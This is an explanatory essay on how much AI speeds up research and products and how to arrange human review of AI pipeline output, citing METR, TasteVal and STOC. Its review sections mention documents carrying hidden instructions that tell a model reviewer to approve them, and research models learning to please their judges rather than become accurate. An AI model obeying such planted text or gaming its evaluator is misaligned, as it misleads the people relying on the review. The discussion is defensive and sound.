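| 1 | Safety and dose, in a few dozen people | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| 2 | Signs of benefit, in up to a few hundred patients | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |
| 3 | Benefit and safety, in hundreds or thousands | Too few to count | 58% |

AI-discovered drugs seem to have a real advantage in phase 1. Even with only 24 drugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%, well above the usual rate. For phase 2 the interval runs from about 12% to 74%, so AI-discovered drugs could be much better than others at that stage or much worse.

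The comparison has other weaknesses. In the industry figures, a drug counts as a success only if it moves on to the next phase, and companies often drop safe drugs for lack of money, so the two counts may not be fully comparable. Some of the AI-discovered drugs also acted on targets that biologists already understood well, which makes success more likely whoever designs the molecule. These counts are three years old, and many more such drugs have entered trials since.

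The pattern is still plausible. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the body absorbs the molecule, how long the molecule lasts there and whether it is poisonous. Chemists can measure many of these properties beforehand, so a model has plenty of data to learn from. Phase 2 is the first serious test of the target, and a model has little human data to learn from when the target is new. If AI has become good at designing molecules but not at choosing targets, its drugs should do well in phase 1 and about as well as anyone else's in phase 2.

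### Where an error would show first

Each stage of testing exposes some errors and misses others, and the later stages are much more expensive.

| Stage | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A chemist reads the protocol | Known hazards and incompatible ingredients | Problems the chemist hasn't met before |
| Robotic screen | Ideas that work on only a few starting materials | A fault that all the samples share |
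| Repeat by hand | Effects of tiny volumes or of the robot | A mistake in how the team interprets its data |
| Repeat by another laboratory | Reliance on one laboratory's equipment or unwritten skill | Whether the product is any use |
| Cells and animals | Many poisons, and compounds that miss their target | Differences between animals and people |
| Phase 1 trial | Common side effects that appear quickly | Whether the drug treats the disease |
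| Phase 2 trial | A target that has little to do with the disease | Small benefits and uncommon harms |
| Phase 3 trial | Benefits that were only luck in a small trial | Rare harms, and harms that take years |

An error in choosing a drug's target can take longer to discover than an error in designing the molecule. If Chemistry42 had designed a molecule that didn't block TNIK, a test-tube experiment would have shown it within days. If PandaOmics had chosen the wrong protein, the molecule could still have passed every laboratory test of how well it blocked that protein, and then phase 1. The mistake would probably have been discovered only when patients failed to improve, years after the handoff. A drug pipeline's operator therefore has more reason to pay for an independent check of the target than for another check of the molecule.

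In materials, the A-Lab dispute suggests sending a sample to a specialist who wasn't involved in the prediction before anyone announces the result or builds on it. In the Gemini project, the error showed up on the first plate, about as early as a physical test could have found it, and wasted some reagents and a week.

Some errors will get past all these stages. In the rentosertib trial, 54 people received the drug. If it caused a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there was about a 5% chance that any of the 54 would have had it. A trial would need to give the drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The haulage company has the same problem with its battery additive. If one cell in 100,000 catches fire, a laboratory that tests 200 cells will almost certainly see no fires, but a fleet of vans with several thousand cells each could have its first within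 months.

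## Estimating how much faster technology would arrive

The haulage company wants to know when its vans will have longer-lasting batteries. A research model may propose an additive in an afternoon, but the cells still need weeks of charging and discharging. To estimate the date, the company can list every stage between the idea and its use, and write down how long each one takes. It then divides each duration by the amount AI speeds up that stage, and adds up the results:

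new total = *d*₁/*s*₁ + *d*₂/*s*₂ + … + *d*ₙ/*s*ₙ.

Here *d* is a stage's present duration and *s* is its speed-up, which is 1 if AI makes no difference to it.

### A drug and a software product

Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, with four years of research and design followed by six years of trials and approval. If AI makes research and design ten times as fast, those four years shrink to 0.4 and the drug arrives after 6.4 years, so the whole process is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if research and design took no time, the drug would still take six years. Also halving the time for trials and approval would cut the total from 6.4 years to 3.4.

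Now take a software product that needs ten weeks, and speed up the research and coding by the same factor.

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and coding | 8 weeks | 0.8 weeks |
| Testing | 1 week | 1 week |
| Human review | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | 10 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Review's share of the total | 10% | 36% |

Before the speed-up, dropping the review would have cut the time to release from ten weeks to nine, which few managers would think worth the risk. Now it would cut the time from 2.8 weeks to 1.8. The review takes no longer than it used to and catches as many faults, but it has become an obvious step to cut for anyone in a hurry. Testing takes just as long, but a company can speed it up by buying more computers, while a reviewer still needs time to read.

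These sums leave out time spent waiting. If the team now finishes a program every 0.8 weeks and its test bench needs a week for each, the backlog grows by one program every four weeks. After 20 weeks, five programs are waiting, and a new one takes 7.8 weeks to finish instead of 2.8. The sums also assume that one stage ends before the next begins. If stages overlap, the company should add up only the times in the longest chain of stages where each has to wait for the one before it.

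People may also change what they work on when one stage becomes much faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the stage method would make the whole job about 1.8 times as fast. In all of Kwa's models, the gain is above a factor of 2, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The stage method can give too low a figure because it assumes the same mix of work, while researchers may take on projects that weren't worthwhile when coding was slower.

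### How long discoveries have taken to reach people

Past products give a rough idea of the durations to put in the list.

| Discovery | Product | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, 1928 | Mass production, 1944 | 16 years |
| A cathode for lithium-ion batteries, 1980 | First commercial battery, 1991 | 11 years |
| CRISPR gene editing, 2012 | First approved treatment, 2023 | 11 years |
| The transformer, the design behind most language models, 2017 | Use in Google Search, 2019 | 2 years |

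These examples are famous successes, so they can't show the average delay, and they leave out every discovery that came to nothing. Their delays also had different causes. For about a decade after Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin, few people tried to purify it, and having many AI researchers could shorten a delay like that. The CRISPR treatment, by contrast, spent about five years in trials and approval.

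The Covid-19 vaccines show how much people can shorten the later stages. Drawing on decades of earlier research, Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, so design took about 1% of the time. Companies saved years on the rest by overlapping the trial phases and manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, with governments bearing much of the financial risk. The virus was also spreading so fast that a trial with 30,000 volunteers recorded enough infections to test the vaccine within a few months. A trial for a rare or slow disease doesn't have that advantage.

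### The case for decades of progress in a few years

Karnofsky argued that AI able to automate research could cause an explosion in scientific and technological progress. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Their arguments have much in common, and the shared case needs roughly these premises:

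1. A shortage of researchers is the main limit on technological progress.
2. AI will be able to do all the thinking that research and development require.
3. Developers can multiply AI researchers much faster than the human research workforce grows.
4. The extra research will more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find.
5. The resulting technology will come into use soon after its discovery.

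Karnofsky supports the first three premises mainly by arguing that people are the one input to innovation that nobody can quickly produce more of. AI researchers could copy themselves, run at different speeds, and find cheaper ways to make more AI researchers, who would then have more ideas. He explains that this loop hasn't started with existing computers because they can't do everything that having ideas and copying themselves requires, so people still have to do the rest. The word "all" in the second premise therefore matters, because if AI did 90% of the thinking instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would be only ten times as fast.

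MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI's contribution matches that of human researchers, total research effort would rise sharply even if AI's growth slowed considerably.

Whether this is enough depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated that American research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a century of progress would make each further step about 200 times as hard. Making that progress in a decade also means going ten times as fast, so by the end the world would need about 2,000 times its present research effort. If AI's research effort grew tenfold a year after matching people's, it would reach that level in a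 little over three years. This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, which is optimistic because some of them will duplicate each other's work.

The premise about harder ideas is therefore less of an obstacle than it looks. The weaker premises are that researchers are the main thing in short supply and that discoveries are quickly put to use.

### Experiments, slow stages and slow adoption

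Many of the facts that research needs come only from physical experiments. The haulage company cannot use reasoning alone to predict how a battery will age in a cold depot if nobody has measured anything similar. If experiments take most of the time, extra researchers will mostly wait for results.

Robots can run some experiments faster, as A-Lab's do, but they can't speed up experiments that measure a slow process, such as scarring in a patient's lungs.

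Better simulation would let researchers skip some experiments. If a simulator could reliably reject nine in ten useless additives, the company would avoid most of its cell tests. It would still have to test the remaining additives. Simulators are also least reliable for materials unlike those they were built on, which are often the ones a research model prioritizes.

Running experiments in parallel can save more time. Twenty experiments that each last two months take 40 months one after another and two months side by side. However, when all 20 start together, none can build on the results of another. A compromise might be five rounds of ten experiments, which would take ten months but use more materials. Recruiting more volunteers can also shorten a trial that has to wait for a certain number of infections, but not one that tests whether a treatment still works after a year.

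In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised a more general objection, that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve. When every task is needed, the slow ones come to take up nearly all the time, as trials and approval do in the drug example. With research already down to 0.4 years, the company would have to cut the remaining six years to 0.6 for the drug to arrive ten times as fast.

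A supporter of rapid progress can reply that AI will also work on the slow tasks. It could find patients for trials, prepare applications to regulators, or discover early signs in the blood that predict whether a drug will help. This reply is reasonable, but it requires evidence that AI speeds up each of the other stages as well as research.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that even a finished product changes little until people adopt it. They argue that adoption happens only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, and is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Adoption can go in the list as one more stage. If a drug needs five years after approval to reach most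 of the patients it could help, the tenfold speed-up in research cuts the total from 15 years to 11.4, making the whole process only 1.3 times as fast.

Software can spread much faster, especially if the company that develops it is also the customer. Google could install AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in its own data centres without having to persuade an outside customer to adopt it. A century of progress in a decade therefore seems much more plausible for algorithms than for medicines or power stations, and an average over all technology would hide most of what a pipeline's operator needs to know.

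### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best current measurements come from AI research, where both the experiments and the product are software. A METR team equivalent to two or three full-time staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them in detail.

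METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

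The result also depends on models the public hasn't seen. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue this.

METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and it found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders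 largely have to trust the 80% estimate.

A new training method can also speed up progress, even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models are a weaker explanation of Anthropic's acceleration, though, because METR's earlier comparison period already included the first ones.

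More computing power for experiments is a better candidate, since METR ruled out only faster growth in the computation used for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to buy them more computing power, and that counting this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

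software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much research labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if the company also doubles its computing power. Someone who looked only at the doubled progress could easily credit AI researchers with work that the extra chips made possible.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Capabilities depend on both training computation and algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four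 to nine times, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment, and calls the estimate very uncertain. If it is right, researchers work about ten times as fast while their product improves about twice as fast, which is a real case of the pattern in the drug example. The pattern would then hold even in a field with no patients to recruit or regulator to wait for.

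A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot covered one task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

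### How well models choose experiments

When experiments are slow or expensive, choosing them well saves more time than thinking quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill with a setup much like a two-model pipeline. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt at one of the eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data, could use one graphics chip for up to 40 hours. The 24 human experts used the same coding model, and *TasteVal* compared the AI models with the best human attempt at each task.

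The measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs,

both to reach the same score. If the expert's best result took 40 hours and a model matched it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

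The quality of the final results has improved more slowly. Models' scores after all 40 hours, relative to the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, even though the newest models reach a good solution much sooner. Recent progress should therefore help an operator who wants an adequate battery additive quickly more than one who wants a better additive than anyone has found.

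Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published parts, and none included a newly invented component. The human experts hadn't invented anything either, so this isn't a weakness of AI alone. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

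Separating experiment design from coding didn't slow the research, but it cost almost twice as much. The multiplier was 0.80 when Opus 4.8 did both jobs as one system and 0.84 when the work was divided, a difference well within chance.

### From AI research to other fields

All eight tasks had a fast, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but it is what one would expect. The scoring method is usually hidden in real research too, so most fields are more like this version of the tasks.

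TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile question, which is a separate skill. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This test also covered only one field, but it suggests that skill at designing studies may carry over to other subjects sooner than skill at choosing what to study.

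Even where the skill carries over, the time saved depends on how many rounds of experiments a project needs. Suppose the haulage company expects its chemists to find the additive after six rounds of cell tests, each lasting two months. A model that needs 2.3 times fewer rounds should find it in three, cutting the search from 12 months to six. A drug's final trial is a single round, so choosing experiments better can't shorten it, though it may improve the odds that the trial succeeds.

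Findings from AI research are therefore most useful for estimating the speedup in other work where experiments take hours and a computer can score them, such as writing faster code or designing circuits. For chemistry and materials, an operator can assume the same improvement in choosing experiments but should use the laboratory's own figures for how long each experiment takes. For medicine, the findings help somewhat in estimating the first four years of the drug example but are almost no help with the other six.

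### Measuring the time from discovery to product

None of these studies recorded when a product reached anyone outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures would help people follow the pace of AI development inside companies, but they wouldn't show whether batteries or medicines were arriving sooner.

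To estimate how much faster technology would arrive, someone has to record at least three dates for each research result: when the research model or person reported it, when a working implementation first existed, and when people outside the developer began to use it. Recording dates for the stages in between, and listing waiting time separately, would show where any time was saved.

To analyse these dates, a government should take all the results from one year, including those that never led to anything, and measure what share was in use after one year, two years and five. It can then compare those shares with the ones for earlier years' results. Looking only at products that have already arrived would make the lags seem too short, because the slower products would be missing. For example, if the government looks at the end of 2026 at products based on results from 2025 or later, every lag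 it finds will be under two years.

The share of results that become products could fall even while technology speeds up. If AI produces ten times as many results and three times as many become products, the share drops by 70%. The government should therefore also count products, and compare the time from result to product for similar products, such as new and older battery chemistries.

A shorter lag can also come from skipping checks. The same records should therefore include recalls, withdrawn drugs and emergency software fixes, along with how long each product spent in testing and review. If the haulage company gets its new batteries six months sooner because a model found the additive in three rounds instead of six, AI has sped up the work. Cutting the ageing test from six months to one would also deliver the batteries sooner, but only by checking less, as the software team did when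 it dropped its review.

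## Arranging human review that can still find errors

The haulage company decides to keep reviewing its software, even though review now takes more than a third of the time to release. Whether the review finds any errors depends on where in the pipeline a person looks, what they can see, how long they have, and whether they can stop the work. The reviewer's signature doesn't show whether they read what they approved.

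### Where people should step in

A few well-placed human interventions may work better than having a person approve every step. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages, from searching the literature to writing a paper. They ran it on ten topics with seven patterns of human input, scored each resulting paper from 1 to 10, and counted 5 or more as acceptable.

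| Human input | Valid papers (of 10) | Mean score | Acceptable papers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six chosen points | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Every phase boundary | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Three early points only | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three late points only | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

The six points were the choice of literature, the hypotheses, the experimental design, the analysis, the draft and the final quality check. Early and late advice fixed different problems. On one topic, early advice cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60, few enough for the system to finish. Late advice kept a paper's conclusions in line with its measurements but couldn't supply measurements the experiment hadn't produced.

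Another topic called for comparing methods for testing statistical models on small samples. In the run without human input, all eight methods gave a result of zero, and the system wrote a paper anyway. Its automatic check on the numbers passed because the zeros were real measurements. In the six-point version, the advice included checking that the methods gave different results, and the paper scored 8 instead of 4.

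However, the researchers scripted the interventions instead of using live reviewers, so the experiment shows where good advice helps, but not whether a busy person would give it. The poor result for approval at all 23 stages is also puzzling. Every arrangement received the same advice at the stages it covered, so this one should have included the advice from all six chosen points. Liu and colleagues think the extra approvals added noise, but with only ten topics some of the gap could be luck. The paper also gives two counts of the interventions in the six-point version, six and 19, perhaps because the system could ask for more help when it was unsure.

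The system uses the reviewer's past decisions to learn when to ask for review. It pauses more often at stages where the reviewer has overruled it and less often where the reviewer has usually approved. This saves time if the approvals were careful, but if the reviewer was approving without reading, the system will learn to stop asking.

The haulage company could hold its first review before the model building the software writes any code, when a person can still ask whether the test data include rush hour. A second review, before installation, could compare the claimed saving with the measured one.

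### What the reviewer can see

A person who sees only the finished product may notice that something is wrong but be unable to tell why. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) asked a coding agent to write programs that arrange a house, some trees and one or two cars in a 3D scene. A person looked at the resulting picture, but not the code, and told the agent what was wrong. The researchers did ten runs at each of three levels of detail in the instructions, and no run produced a fully correct scene.

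In the clearest failure, the program treated the ground as an obstacle, so every spot it tried for a tree counted as a collision, and it ran out of time before placing anything. The person reported that the trees and cars were missing. The agent rewrote its checks, and the trees and cars appeared, but some overlapped the house. When the person reported the overlap, the agent went back to checking everything, including the ground, and the original failure returned.

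The researchers then added one instruction, to leave the ground out of the collision checks. The agent succeeded in all three new tests, each within three rounds of feedback, so it could evidently write the code once it knew the cause. But the researchers knew the cause when they wrote the instruction, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer with access to the code would have found it. The study also covered only one task, one evaluator and one family of models.

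*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small case study of code repair. The repair succeeded in all five runs when the feedback named the root cause. Feedback that gave only the error sometimes worked and sometimes led to worse code, while general encouragement to improve led to extensive code changes that didn't fix the problem.

Reading all the code would take much of the time the pipeline was meant to save. Wang and Wang suggest showing the reviewer some signals from inside the program, such as timeouts and repeated collisions. The haulage company's map of routes would look normal even if the planner had run out of time on 40 of 900 routes and reused the previous day's, so the company could report this in a note beside the map.

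### How a model's prediction can sway people

The reviewer usually sees the research model's conclusion along with its evidence, and the conclusion may affect how they read the evidence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied a related effect in 1,305 people. In the main experiments, participants could take a closed box alone or together with a second box that always held $1. They were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the closed box held $3 if the AI expected them to take it alone and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking the closed box alone.

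In the first experiment, 41% of people gave up the certain dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. Across the first two experiments, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), although no AI had predicted anything. In a later five-round experiment, some of the effect remained even when people saw the predictions fail repeatedly.

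Ding and colleagues infer that a reviewer may accept a capable research model's framing instead of testing it. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the predictions were about people's own choices and nobody in the study reviewed any research. In another experiment, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect, so replacing the model's summary with an expert's might not help.

Ding and colleagues also describe research on how people use AI advice. Explanations help people tell good advice from bad only under some conditions. In one study, an exercise meant to expose a model's weaknesses made people rely on it less overall, without making them more selective. In a large study, an AI narrowed people's options to a carefully chosen shortlist, and people using the shortlist did better than either people or the AI alone.

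As an easy precaution, the haulage company could show the reviewer the method and data first and ask for a written estimate of the saving before revealing the model's figure of 8%. If the reviewer expected 2%, the company has a specific disagreement to investigate.

### When results arrive faster than people can read them

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. It lists 1,665 for 2027. The programme committee has 99 members, so each member would have about 17 papers to read even if every paper had only one reader.

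STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the expected growth in submissions to AI tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers worry that these people won't be able to answer basic questions about their own work. For 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions, which must be public and carry the authors' names. Authors must be human, disclose any substantive use of AI, and record a 20- to 30-minute talk on each paper. Reviewers may also use AI, but they remain responsible for their decisions.

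STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to give a talk in person, and a paper without one counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The rule puts most of the extra work on authors and gives reviewers a quick way to turn away papers that nobody understands. It won't necessarily catch errors, because an author can give a clear talk about a false proof. STOC describes its policies as experiments and won't announce decisions until February 2027.

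Other conferences are also limiting submissions. Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR tripled to 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now lets each author submit up to 20 papers, or only one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field.

Because a two-model pipeline has no human author to give a talk, its operator could require an engineer to explain each product before it joins the review queue, and limit how many products each engineer can submit.

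Two people using AI agents can now produce a backlog of work for themselves to review. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that they gave groups of agents a field or topic, access to papers and software, and instructions to keep making progress. They supplied no scientific ideas and paid $800 a month for subscriptions. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical areas, including 22 complete drafts, and proposed eight programmes of experiments.

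Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that one person would need about 160 working days to review all 53 items, at three days per item. They think three days is probably too short for a careful check. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have reviewed so far, but that is little evidence about the rest. They also haven't checked that the formal statements in the agents' Lean proofs match the claims in the drafts.

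The agents did find some serious errors themselves. One group first reported certified results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit by agents found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 of the original results were valid. After repairs and a new run, the total was 203. Anyone who had accepted the first report would have relied on dozens of invalid certificates.

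### Twenty products and 90 hours

Suppose the haulage company's pipeline now produces 20 small software products a week, and each needs six hours of review. That makes 120 hours of work a week, but the reviewers have only 90. They finish 15 products a week, so the backlog grows by five. After a year, 260 products are waiting, and a new one waits about 17 weeks for review.

To compare the company's options, suppose that one product in ten has a serious fault, and that a six-hour review catches 80% of these faults. With reviews of four and a half hours, the company could check all 20 products each week, but would catch only 65% of the faults. Suppose also that five of the 20 products would be dangerous if they failed, perhaps because they control a vehicle's brakes, while the other 15 would only cause inconvenience. The table shows the expected number of faulty products that would get through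 in a 50-week year.

| Arrangement | Hours a week | Dangerous products | Other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours on every product | 120 | 5 | 15 |
| Four and a half hours on every product | 90 | 9 | 26 |
| Six hours on 15 products chosen at random, releasing the rest | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| Six hours on all five dangerous products and ten of the others | 90 | 5 | 35 |

Shorter reviews let through fewer faulty products than random sampling because they take three quarters as long as a full review but catch more than three quarters of the faults it would. If the reviewer runs the program in the last 90 minutes of a full review, the shorter review might catch only half the faults, and sampling would do better.

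Sorting by possible harm lets through as many faulty products as random sampling, but half as many faulty products that are dangerous. It depends on someone recognising which products are dangerous. If the sorter mistakes one dangerous product in five for a harmless one, about six faulty dangerous products get through each year, which is still fewer than the nine under random sampling. The model that built a product shouldn't sort it alone, because if it is wrong about what the product does, it will probably be wrong about the danger too.

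Sampling is still useful within the lower-risk group. If the company chooses the ten less dangerous products at random, it can also use the faults it finds to estimate how many are in the products it releases unread. Gusev and Bernal Neira similarly recommend that experts check a random sample of the research that agents have already reviewed, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. If experts check 60 accepted results and find no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 5%, which may be acceptable for scheduling software but not for brakes.

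The company could also limit the pipeline to 15 products a week. It would give up the other five, but every product it released would have been fully reviewed. Making the pipeline faster would only lengthen the queue.

### Who can stop the work

A backlog is dangerous only if products are released before they are reviewed. If the building model can install software without approval, the company will release five unreviewed products every week. Requiring a reviewer's approval is safer because it keeps those products on the test server until then, but it also lets managers trace every delay to the reviewer.

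Joe Carlsmith, writing about AI research on AI safety, describes a lighter arrangement in which people evaluate the research while it goes ahead and step in only when they find a problem. This avoids making people a bottleneck. It suits work the company can undo, such as a change to next week's delivery schedule, but not a dose of a new drug, which should wait for approval.

Reviewers should have the technical means to stop work as well as the official authority. If they can only record an objection in a spreadsheet while the building model continues, they don't control the work. The company could make every installation require a key held by the review team, so that the building model can't proceed without it. A manager who overrules a reviewer should have to sign the decision and give a reason. It also helps if reviewers don't report to someone whose bonus depends on the release date.

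Reviewers can also reject too few products because they are tired or have learned to trust the system. Ding and colleagues point out that you can't tell careful approval from automatic approval if the record contains only approvals and rejections. The company can test its reviewers the way it tests its checking models, by planting products with known faults. If it plants two a month and reviewers catch 12 of the 24 in a year, they are probably catching much less than the 80% the company assumed. The company must remove the planted products before anyone installs them.

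### Whether models can do the reviewing

Using models as reviewers would make the queue much shorter. Sakana AI and its university partners have built the AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares its automated reviewer with human reviewers. The automated reviewer uses a language model to write five reviews of each paper and combine them into a decision to accept or reject it.

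On papers from 2025, which the model couldn't have seen in training, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy was 0.66, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates:

(share of good papers accepted + share of bad papers rejected) / 2.

Here "good" means that the conference accepted the paper. The automated reviewer and the human reviewers had the same average error rate but tended to make opposite mistakes. The automated reviewer wrongly accepted 52% of the bad papers and wrongly rejected 17% of the good ones, while the human reviewers wrongly accepted 17% of the bad papers and wrongly rejected 52% of the good ones.

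For a pipeline, wrongly accepting a result is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose 1,000 results arrive and 100 are good. With those error rates, the automated reviewer would pass 83 good results and 468 bad ones, so 15% of what it passed would be good. Human reviewers would pass 48 good results and 153 bad ones, so 24% would be good. Neither kind of review would be enough by itself. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different papers, and conference decisions depend on novelty and presentation as well as correctness.

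Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop, whose reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had selected the system's most promising outputs at each stage. The team judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. These models are now old, so current systems may write and review better.

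Model judges have known biases besides favouring long answers or their own work. Ding and colleagues report that a judge can give the same verdict every time and still be swayed by the order in which it sees the answers. Judges also favour text that is statistically familiar to them, whatever its quality. If an operator repeatedly trains or selects a research model by its reviewer's scores, the model can learn to match the reviewer's preferences without becoming more accurate. A document can also contain hidden instructions that tell the reviewer to approve it. Operators should remove hidden text from a handoff document before a model reviews it, and prevent the reviewing model from following any instructions in it.

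Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine model judges can be worth only about two independent votes. A standard approximation shows why:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth two independent ones when *r* is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3.

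Models have more trouble judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to rate model-written proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the final test kept 92 pairs of proposals on which people had strong preferences and tended to agree. The best model chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. With 92 pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so this is only weak evidence that it did better than guessing, which would give 50%.

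An operator should find out how often a model disagrees with experts, and why, before replacing their judgement with the model's. Agreement with experts still doesn't prove that a proposal is good, because the experts may share a mistaken view. For now, models seem more useful for finding specific faults, which a person or a test can confirm, than for deciding what to build.

### Judging the process as well as the product

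Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate AI research. In output-focused evaluation, people examine the work directly, perhaps with help from other AI systems. In process-focused evaluation, they study the AI that produced the work and how developers made that AI, then judge how far to trust its work on tasks where they can't check the answers. Patients do something similar when they ask about a surgeon's training and record, since they can rarely judge the stitches themselves.

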